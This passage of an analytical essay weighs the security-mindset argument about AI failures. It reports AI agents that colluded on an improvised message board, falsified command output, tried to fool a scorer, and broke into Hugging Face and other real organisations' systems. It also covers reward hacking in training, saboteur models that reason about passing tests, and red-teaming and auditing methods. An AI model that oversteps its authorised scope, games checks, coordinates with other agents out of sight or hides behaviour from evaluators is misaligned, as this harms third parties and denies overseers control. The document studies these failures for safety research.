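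According to CyberScoop, AISI's researchers found no link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. This is only partly reassuring, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it cheats, and cheating includes both searching the internet for an answer and breaking into an unrelated system. The researchers attributed the cheating to the techniques developers use in training. When a user challenged the behaviour, fewer than half of the models' answers called it wrong, so these models seem less ready to disavow it than the ones METR questioned in 2025.

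Shah was thus right that models would learn what people want, but the knowledge has restrained them less than he expected.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The clearest case so far of agents doing damage while pursuing a task happened in July 2026. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well several of its models could attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked.

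OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. No person had told them to do this, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know it was happening. OpenAI investigated after a security alert on 19 July, six days after the last significant attack.

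Tasks that seemed impossible were a large part of the cause. No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those probably had no solution. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, these tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a task that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

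The agents found a universal way to cheat within four hours, according to a summary of METR's investigation by Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, who took part in it. They had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could have passed by submitting them, because OpenAI's version of the test checked only the flag. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. Hundreds of agents then spent days trying to get past a check that did not exist, and their scores did not improve.

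METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. The agents were trying to find records of other ExploitGym runs that would reveal how the scorer worked, which seemed to be a higher priority than stealing answers. These models write out their reasoning as they work, so the investigators could read the reasons agents gave for joining. Greenblatt reported that the most common reason was to learn about the scorer. Other reasons included finding the solution to a particular task and obtaining access or passwords that the whole group could use.

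OpenAI gave more weight to the agents' search for solutions, which it called a primary driver of the incident. METR's explanation seems to fit the attack itself better, because many of the agents were already confident that their task had no solution, and OpenAI acknowledged that in many cases agents continued the attack days after finding the correct flag. Neither account is complete. OpenAI set the scope of METR's investigation, and METR's team had six days there and relied heavily on AI tools of uneven reliability to read about 1,300 very long records. Both accounts agree that the agents were trying to pass a test.

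### How the behaviour spread and how training had rewarded it

Most of the agents OpenAI started never joined the board, but METR counted 533 that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of those quickly took part. Many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway. When one agent found a way in and shared it, hundreds of others could use it. As with the purchasing program, the outcome depended on the best find among many, so an agent's average behaviour would have been a poor guide to it.

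Some agents even risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, which can't be explained simply as each agent maximizing its own score. METR attributed participation in the attack partly to a general inclination to help "peers". OpenAI thought the unauthorised cooperation had probably developed from training in which agents were allowed to work together and did better as a result.

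OpenAI had also patched an earlier form of the problem. Agents in training had been leaving each other messages since May, and by 4 July their activity had taken down the system that stored the messages. The security team closed a known route to greater access, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the system, which erased the agents' message board. On 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuild as complete, an agent set up a new board. The repair had fixed the known faults, but the agents still had a reason to look for others. The people who handled the repair had not understood that agents were using the system to communicate, although another team at OpenAI had seen signs of it in late May.

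Afterwards, OpenAI reviewed the training of the model mainly responsible. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It reached the hidden original, copied it exactly and received a reward. In another, the agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of the computer it was running on and changed the time that way.

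Rewarding these actions made similar ones more likely, and OpenAI found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems increased as training went on. The company says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but it discovered these only when it reviewed the records after the incident, using monitoring improved for that review.

### What this does to Pope's argument

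The incident is consistent with Pope's claim that the laws of training are not an adversary. Training rewarded the cheating because it scored well, and would have rewarded honest solutions in the same way if agents had found them. Developers can therefore reduce the cheating by correcting the tasks and rewards.

Pope's claim that the adversarial pressure comes from users fits the incident less well. On the message board, agents put pressure on each other. Some recruited others for experiments that would probably end their runs. When one agent hesitated over unauthorised code, another set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. Many of these agents did badly on Pope's own test, which is whether a system heads towards situations in which it will misbehave.

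The agents also deliberately looked for ways to fool the scorer, treating it as an opponent and trying to predict what it would check. In at least 96 of the records METR examined, about 7% of the total, an agent had falsified the output of a command, although the cases that investigators found were all small tests. The agents had started out trying to pass and had become adversaries of one particular safeguard. Pope's concession that the security mindset is appropriate once a misaligned AI exists therefore applies to agents like these, whose actions OpenAI itself describes as misaligned.

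Bensinger's warning that a wide search can produce an adversary also seems more plausible after July. But the agents were much less hostile than the systems MIRI feared. Greenblatt reported that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and that almost all the deception was aimed at the automatic scorer.

OpenAI called the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, extreme persistence and messages from other agents. The agents also had fewer safeguards than OpenAI's products. When OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. This is a strong reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary chatbot. METR found that a request not to cheat had little effect, but the two findings are compatible because the tests used different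 models and ChatGPT's setup involves more than a single request.

The incident was also the kind of warning Shah had hoped for, and OpenAI called it a "warning shot". The company locked away the model, delayed other training and isolated its agents more tightly. Only a search for new variants would show whether these measures block routes other than those the agents used in July.

### Which searchers have people now observed?

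Jailbreaks have shown for years that people search for faults in AI systems. METR's and AISI's measurements, and now the Hugging Face incident, show that agents also exploit faults while trying to complete their tasks. Training can push a system into its faults too, though this is documented only in a limited form. OpenAI has shown that training rewarded and strengthened ways of cheating that nobody intended.

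The more serious version of the argument about training remains a forecast. Christiano suggested that training might find policies that seek influence for its own sake. Such a policy would score well, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence, so training would keep it. He wrote that he did not know how often this would happen compared with finding policies that simply do what people want.

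An early experiment on a related idea gave little support to this fear. According to Pope, someone built an artificial case in which gradient descent produced a self-reinforcing pattern that exploited flaws in the training process. When another researcher later raised the number of dimensions from 16 to 1,000, the results were very different and weakly suggested that such patterns become less likely as the number of dimensions grows. Real networks have vastly more dimensions than either version, and people drew different conclusions from the experiment.

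Recent assessments are more worrying but are still about what could happen. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people's knowledge. The Hugging Face agents did gather passwords and access, as an influence-seeking system would. But most of the material METR read links this to passing the test, and the agents lost interest in Hugging Face partly because they found nothing there to help them trick the scorer.

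The later events are harder to interpret. Between 13 and 19 July, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full administrator access to a research cluster. METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so it did not examine why the agents did this.

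## Are most AI failures accidents, and does that answer the argument?

Most AI failures, unlike the attack on Hugging Face, happen during ordinary use, without anyone searching for a fault. For example, a lawyer files a brief citing court cases that a chatbot made up, or a robotaxi drives onto a flooded road.

One reply to the security mindset argument is that most AI failures are accidents. If the harm comes mainly from errors, careless integration with other software, and people relying on systems that aren't dependable, developers should put most of their effort into reliability. Testing and patching suits that work because random tests first find the faults that users run into most often. Waymo's crash record suggests how much developers can achieve this way. On this view, most of the time spent imagining clever attackers would be better spent on the failures that actually hurt people.

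Security tests can neglect accidents. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of events involving AI agents, including 92 failures that no attacker had triggered. In a typical accident, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database, although its user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 security tests for agents, and found that every test involved an attacker. A developer who relied on those tests alone would not learn whether an agent deletes databases when no attacker is involved.

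### Do the records show that most failures are accidents?

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms that anyone can add to. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 by theme:

| Theme | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in legal filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
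| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 11 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Public-sector decisions | 8 |
| Jobs and pricing | 5 |

Scams, political influence and sexual images make up 43% of the total, and in most of those cases somebody meant to deceive or hurt people. Errors in documents and mishaps with physical systems make up 25%.

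An MIT tracker uses language models to classify every incident in the database, and it tags about half as intentional. According to MIT, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. TechRound reports a separate count by Cybernews, in which 179 of the 346 incidents recorded in 2025 involved deepfakes.

These counts weaken the claim that most failures are accidents, but they also give little support to the security mindset argument. A scammer who clones a daughter's voice to extort money from her mother doesn't need to find a fault in the voice generator. Only a few of the 148 incidents clearly involve someone exploiting a fault. In one, a person reportedly used a Morse code message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in tokens. In another, someone hid instructions in a Brazilian court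 petition to manipulate an AI system.

Kumar and colleagues' registry is more useful here because it leaves out deepfakes:

| Type of record | Records | With real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability that someone disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Attacks and accidents account for nearly equal numbers of the harmful events collected by Kumar and colleagues. Attacks outnumber accidents in the full set of 487 records, but 285 of those records come from researchers looking for weaknesses, and only five of the 285 involved real harm. Kumar and colleagues warn that their collection can't show how often agents fail. It also counts a campaign with many victims as a single record.

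### How reporting skews the shares

None of these collections is a random sample. Atherton noticed reports of manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, searched back through the local press, and added a cluster of earlier cases. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harms occur.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles its *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* by scanning the news automatically. Its count therefore depends less on what an editor decides to research, but it still depends on what journalists cover. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the reports into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, cyberattacks and privacy. A theme like privacy can include both deliberate abuse and honest mistakes, so we can't tell from the themes what share of the reports describe accidents.

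Companies know about many mishaps that never reach the news. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the stock-market filings of the companies involved, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Small accidents that a company fixes quietly are therefore probably missing from the databases, which favours the reply. But attacks that nobody noticed are missing too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) argues that, because of under-reporting, the databases probably give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm. We can't work out the proportion of accidents to attacks from lower bounds on each, though.

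Errors in classifying incidents are a smaller worry, at least for intent. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents. On questions of cause, which include intent, every model matched the experts' agreed answers more closely than the experts matched each other, though 10 incidents is a very small sample.

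### Do models fail consistently or at random?

Incident records describe systems people have already used. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked how models will fail as they take on harder tasks. A model might fail consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably, in a way that serves no goal.

They divided a model's error into two parts with a standard formula, error = bias² + variance. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers vary across repeated attempts at the same task. They called the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence".

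Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a squared error of 100, all of it from bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A model that answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of the error comes from variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If it answers 100 half the time and 120 the other half, the average squared error is 200, half of it from variance, and the error-incoherence is 0.5. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

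They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, real programming problems, and questions about risky behaviour such as resisting shutdown. The models usually attempted each question or problem at least 30 times. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a simple optimization procedure.

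In every setting, the random share of the error grew as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could have been because harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, although about as accurate as the shorter ones.

Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent than those of smaller models on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. In the imitation task, larger models improved faster at aiming for the right target than at moving steadily towards it.

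Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like an AI pursuing a goal nobody trained it to pursue. Their example is an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### What critics said about the study

A critic writing as RobertM objected to this conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so a system that hardly ever makes a mistake can still score very high if its few mistakes are random. Such a system could still pursue a harmful goal competently. A broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also thought most of the experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving as models got larger.

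One of the researchers replied that "coherence" was a confusing term and that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply, especially for superintelligence. In their blog post, Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between coherence and model intelligence as inconsistent, and the link between coherence and longer tasks as their most robust finding.

That finding has critics too. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This explanation fits multiple-choice questions better than the programming tasks, where the same pattern appeared. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines problems that have different causes and need different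 fixes.

The study supports the accident reply less than its conclusion suggests. Hägele and colleagues believed that the objectives in their tasks were well specified, and worried that a badly specified objective would dominate the errors as models improved. They therefore recommended paying more attention to reward hacking, which is one of the ways a search leads to faults.

Random errors also give no protection against an attacker who keeps trying, because the attacker needs only one bad answer. Averaging several answers can cancel random errors, and the researchers confirmed that variance falls in inverse proportion to the number of answers averaged. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a database.

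### Are agents becoming more reliable?

Agents certainly need more reliability work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions, and made the agents' tools fail at random.

Their measure of consistency for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because people can at least predict what it will do.

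Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose considerably, but reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on the assistant tasks. Most agents handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased a request. The newest models broke fewer rules in the customer service tasks, where the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

Developers therefore can't expect accidents to disappear just because models become more capable. But Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out adversarial attacks, so even a perfect score on their tests would not show how an agent behaves when someone searches for its faults.

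### A human accident and a search in the same event

One event can involve both an accident and a search. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic examined 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests for signs that a model had reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

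In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its simulated target and attacked a real company with the same name. It obtained passwords and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised that the company was real, but that did not make it stop.

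Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a software package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name in a public registry. Fifteen real systems ran the package. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials it stole there to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it identified the target as real.

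Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) similarly records a malfunction due to misconfigured test environments. This fairly describes how the fault arose, since nobody meant to leave the connection open. But the connection did no damage by itself; the models found and used it because they were looking for a way to complete their task.

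Programmers introduce most software faults by accident, including the ones that attackers later exploit. AI faults could likewise be mostly accidental, even if a search triggers the worst failures. The security mindset argument depends on what triggers a fault, not on whether somebody created it deliberately.

The rarity of these incidents also fits the argument. Only about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. If such runs occurred at random, a sample of 3,000 would have had about a 12% chance of including at least one.

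Still, ordinary reliability work could have prevented much of this. Anthropic's remedies include checking every route to the internet, monitoring the tests as they run, and telling models which systems they may attack. If someone had found and closed the open connection beforehand, the models' search could not have reached the internet.

### When rare failures do most of the harm

Even if accidents are much more common than exploited faults, they may not do most of the harm. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that 99 failures in 100 are accidents costing 1 unit each, and that in the remaining one somebody or something exploits a fault at a cost of 1,000. The total cost is 99 + 1,000 = 1,099, and the exploited failure accounts for about 91% of it. Its share depends on how costly it is:

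| Cost of the exploited failure | Share of all harm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 91% |
| 10,000 | 99% |

The illustration assumes that every accident is small, but some real accidents are large. One of the 148 incidents in Atherton's list concerns Google's earthquake alert system, which reportedly underestimated the Kahramanmaraş earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. No attacker was involved. If one of the 99 accidents in the illustration also caused a loss of 1,000, the exploited failure's share of the total would drop from 91% to about 48%.

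*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the severity of agents' failures is often heavy-tailed, meaning most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. The catastrophic ones could be accidents, exploited faults or both.

There is very little evidence on how the harm from exploited failures compares with the harm from accidents. Kumar and colleagues recorded whether each event did real harm, but left financial losses out of their analysis because too few sources reported them. MIT's tracker rates severity and lets users sort the severe incidents by intent. But in the trial with 10 incidents, the two experts' severity ratings had an agreement score of only 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ratings that uncertain can't show whether exploited failures do ten times as much harm as accidents or a thousand times as much.

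Rabanser and colleagues' severity scale can't show it either, because it weights a minor violation at 0.25 and a severe one at 1. With those weights, one severe violation among 99 minor ones would make up only about 4% of the harm. The researchers kept safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging could hide rare disasters.

The shares of accidents and intentional incidents may change. The rise in intentional incidents partly reflects the popularity of image, voice and video generators, which now account for about half of the reports in MIT's tracker. More capable agents may make fewer simple mistakes while getting better at finding faults. Successful reliability work would also change the shares. If developers prevented 90% of the accidents in the original illustration, total harm would fall by only about 8%, and the exploited failure would account for 99% of the remaining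 harm. Reliability work could still be worth doing first if accidents are much easier to prevent.

The shares would be even harder to interpret if, as Shah worries, a chance failure could turn a system into an adversary. A database might record such a case as an accident because nobody intended it, even if most of the damage came from the system's own search for faults.

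## How much does red-teaming find before release?

Another reply to the security mindset argument is that red-teaming finds the dangerous faults in practice. If developers search a system before release as thoroughly as anyone or anything will search it afterwards, they will find any fault the later search could.

Random testing tries inputs in proportion to how often they occur in use. A red team guesses where a system might be weak, tries a few inputs there and follows up the promising ones. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of requests that mix two languages and on nothing else, and such requests make up 1% of those it receives. It then fails on one request in 10,000 overall. Three hundred random tests have about a 3% chance of including a failure, while 300 mixed-language requests have about a 95% chance. But a red team that never thinks of mixing languages won't find the fault, and would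 have had a slightly better chance with random tests.

A red team that finds nothing can't use the rule of three to put a limit on the failure rate, because its tests aren't drawn from the operational profile. Its work is worth much more if it covers the places where later searchers will look.

### What Microsoft's red team learned

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), one of the fullest accounts of red-teaming, draws on more than 80 operations at Microsoft. The Microsoft team starts from the harm a product could do and works back to the ways someone might cause it. It has found that simple tricks often work as well as, and sometimes better than, attacks that use a model's internal mathematics to compute a harmful input. One model that accepts both text and images usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities,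 but often complied when the same instructions were written across an image.

Some of the faults had little to do with AI. An outdated component in a video-processing application let an attacker reach the company's internal systems by uploading a specially made file. Testers who examined only the AI model would have missed this.

The team also plays ordinary users, such as a person in distress who turns to a chatbot, so red-teaming can find some of the accidents that tests built only around attackers miss. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker extracts it.

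Microsoft's team distinguishes red-teaming from benchmarking, which runs a fixed set of tests. A benchmark makes models easy to compare but measures only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. The team's software can generate and score attacks in large numbers, but the team still needs specialists to judge answers about subjects like medicine.

Microsoft made its Phi-3 models safer through repeated rounds of red-teaming and fixing. This is a form of testing and patching in which testers search for failures instead of testing at random. The team still concluded that securing AI systems will never be complete, and that the practical aim is to make attacks not worth carrying out.

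This kind of experience can't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the 100 products had. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer and Sinha (2024) accepted that red-teaming is valuable but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

### What two teams can reveal about the faults neither found

A method called capture-recapture uses the overlap between two red teams' findings to estimate how many faults both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 faults, the other finds 30, and 12 faults are on both lists. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives an estimated total of 40 × 30 / 12 = 100 faults. Together the teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58, so an estimated 42 remain.

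The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. The overlap could easily have been 8 or 16 by chance, which would have made the estimated total 150 or 75.

The method assumes that a fault the first team has found is no easier for the second team to find than any other. In practice some faults are hard for everyone, so the two lists tend to contain the same easy ones. The following system has 200 faults, but on average it would produce exactly the same three numbers:

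| Kind of fault | Number | Found by first team | Found by second team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 | 18 | 10.8 |
| Hard | 160 | 16 | 12 | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The teams would still estimate that 42 faults remain, when the true number is 142. Faults that neither team has any chance of finding don't change the three numbers or the estimate, however many there are.

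Red teams tend to look for the same weaknesses. According to *STAR* (2024), a proposal for making red-teaming more systematic, people who choose their own attacks drift towards familiar or easy weaknesses, especially if the organisers reward finding harms that are easy to identify. Adding people costs more but doesn't guarantee that anyone will look for different weaknesses.

The estimate can also be too high. If one team tests only text and the other only images, they will have few findings in common even if both are thorough. They will also seem to have few in common if they describe the same fault differently, which is a serious problem with language models.

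A team from another organisation may have different testing habits. In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran some of their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models from OpenAI's results.

*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes another way to measure how thorough a search is, by planting faults and counting how many the testers find. If they find 15 of 20 planted faults and 60 real ones, they have apparently found about 75% of the real faults, so there should be about 80 real faults in total. This works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones. Both methods also need the system to stay the same.

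### Searches for planted behaviour

Researchers have tested how well people and AI agents can audit a language model by planting faults for them to find. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting errors in how its answers were rated, and to conceal this objective. In an auditing game they ran in 2025, four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

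That result is encouraging, but with only four teams, it is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%.

AI agents can repeat the same game many times, which people can't do once they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts and tended to fix on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. That is lower than many independent searches should achieve, since just four would have about a 43% chance of at least one success. Either the agents tended to miss the same things or the correct answer sometimes got lost when their findings were combined.

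A second agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious conversations it produced. One reader noted that the agents had missed two of the most dangerous behaviours, which were deliberately doing poor research and writing code that merely passes the tests. Anthropic warned that planted behaviours may not resemble the ones that arise by accident, and that its researchers had developed the first agent on the same game they used to test it.

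A later and much larger trial, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), planted 14 kinds of behaviour in 56 models and trained the models not to admit to them. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, were common, while others needed a trigger. For example, one model was always positive about work by Anthropic researchers but gave everyone else normal feedback.

The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, which could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. With an ordinary chat interface, it identified the planted behaviour 35.5% of the time. The most useful additional tool raised the rate to 58% by having another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue.

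Giving the auditor more tools did not always help. When the researchers gave it summaries of conversations that another auditing program had held with the suspect model, the rate fell to 30.9%. The auditor became better at finding models that deferred to mistaken users, but it often followed false leads from the summaries and missed behaviours it would normally have found. The rate also depended on how the researchers had planted and hidden the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest.

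Repeating an audit makes up for a low detection rate only if the failures are due to chance. An auditor with a 50% chance of finding each behaviour on each attempt will find about 75% of them in two attempts. An auditor that always finds half the behaviours and never finds the rest has the same average, but gains nothing from a second attempt. The auditor in *AuditBench* was partly like the second kind. With the chat interface alone, it identified one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 investigations. In one group of models, it recognised hostility to AI regulation in only 1 of 16. A different tool raised that to 15 of 16, so changing the method helped more than repetition could have.

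People still add something to automated searches. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an auditing agent produced about 2,100 conversations with five models, some of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. A researcher who didn't know which models these were correctly identified the three saboteurs and the two harmless models within two hours. Two of the saboteurs committed obvious sabotage less than 1% of the time in some ordinary coding work, so random testing would have done far worse with so few cases.

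The agent identified only one of the three saboteurs in its report. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, including statements that they intended sabotage, but lost that evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. An audit can therefore produce evidence of a fault without anyone noticing.

Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that this was also an easy case, because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Current detection rates are well above zero, but they don't support the assumption that red-teaming finds nearly everything, particularly if a model conceals what it does.

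### Forecasting failures that testers never see

Developers can sometimes estimate the risk of a failure that hasn't happened in any of their tests. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a jailbreak that fails in one test may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability of failure for each query, either by repeating the query many times or by calculating it from the probabilities that the model assigns to possible words.

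They found that the highest of these probabilities tends to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries succeeds with probability 10⁻⁸, and the most dangerous of 1,000 succeeds with probability 10⁻⁴. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the most dangerous of 10,000 will succeed about once in 100 attempts, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about once in 10. The developers would then expect a serious problem at that scale even though they had never seen a failure. The researchers fitted this kind of curve to the ten highest probabilities in each set of tests.

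They tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. In a broader comparison, forecasts for the single most dangerous query were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries. The average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong. An error of that size may still be acceptable if the alternative is knowing nothing about the risk.

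The method addresses the second premise of the security mindset argument, that dangerous faults are too rare to appear in tests, but not the third. Jones and colleagues assumed that later queries would come from the same source as the test queries. Another model generated all the queries in advance, and nobody changed them in response to the answers. Jones and colleagues acknowledged that real adversaries may adapt.

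A deliberate search doesn't need that assumption, but as Jones and colleagues point out, it can find failures too rare to ever occur in use, and it can miss others by searching the wrong kinds of input. Forecasts and red-teaming are therefore useful for different parts of the problem.

### When a model recognises a test

Red-teaming and forecasting both assume that a model behaves in tests as it will in use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is in a test, can undermine this assumption. For example, when someone asked one of the saboteurs in Treutlein and colleagues' audit to release another model without permission, the saboteur considered whether the situation was real or a test. It reasoned that refusing in a test "might build trust" and win it more freedom for sabotage later. After finding no support for the supposed authorisation, it refused.

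Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, the testers will measure a rate of 1%. If it recognises every test, they will measure zero, however many they run. More tests make the measured rate more precise, but they don't correct the underestimate.

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported in 2025 that after they trained a model not to act covertly, the share of test runs in which it mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%. The training may have partly taught the model to recognise tests, which makes it harder to tell how much its behaviour improved.

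If the model recognised only those 20.6% of tests, the distortion would be modest, with a true misbehaviour rate of 5% appearing as about 4%. But a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so 20.6% is a lower limit on the share it recognised. Other models mention tests far more often. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic saw the rate of such mentions rise from 20% to 80% while it was training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

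Li and colleagues measured recognition more directly. They showed 12 models 413 records of tests and 333 of real use and asked which were which. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Scores ranged from 76% to 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's other models, but even the best made many mistakes.

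These figures probably overstate how often models recognize tests unprompted, because the researchers asked them directly. They would be too low if a model hid that it recognized a test. Models also seem to represent the difference between test prompts and real ones internally. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple statistical test on the internal states of six models could tell them apart, scoring above 70% on the same scale.

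It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that models' behaviour changes little when they write that they are being tested. But Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which models behaved differently after researchers altered the internal signals associated with recognising a test. Both findings could be right if what a model writes about a test is a poor guide to what influences its behaviour. The effect can also go in either direction, since a model may behave worse when it believes its actions have no real consequences.

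*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an opinion on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

### Can testers build tests from real use?

One way to make tests look real is to build them from real conversations. In 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed taking a user's conversation with an older model, removing the model's last reply, and having the new model write another. A forecast based on such conversations would also reflect how people use the product.

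Li and colleagues found a weakness in this approach. To every model they tested, conversations with Claude looked more like real use than conversations with GPT or Gemini, mainly because of how Claude writes. The difference remained when the researchers had another model regenerate the last nine messages, so older replies still in a conversation can affect whether it looks real. Testers can reduce this problem by using conversations with earlier models from the same family, but an unreleased model has no real conversations of its own.

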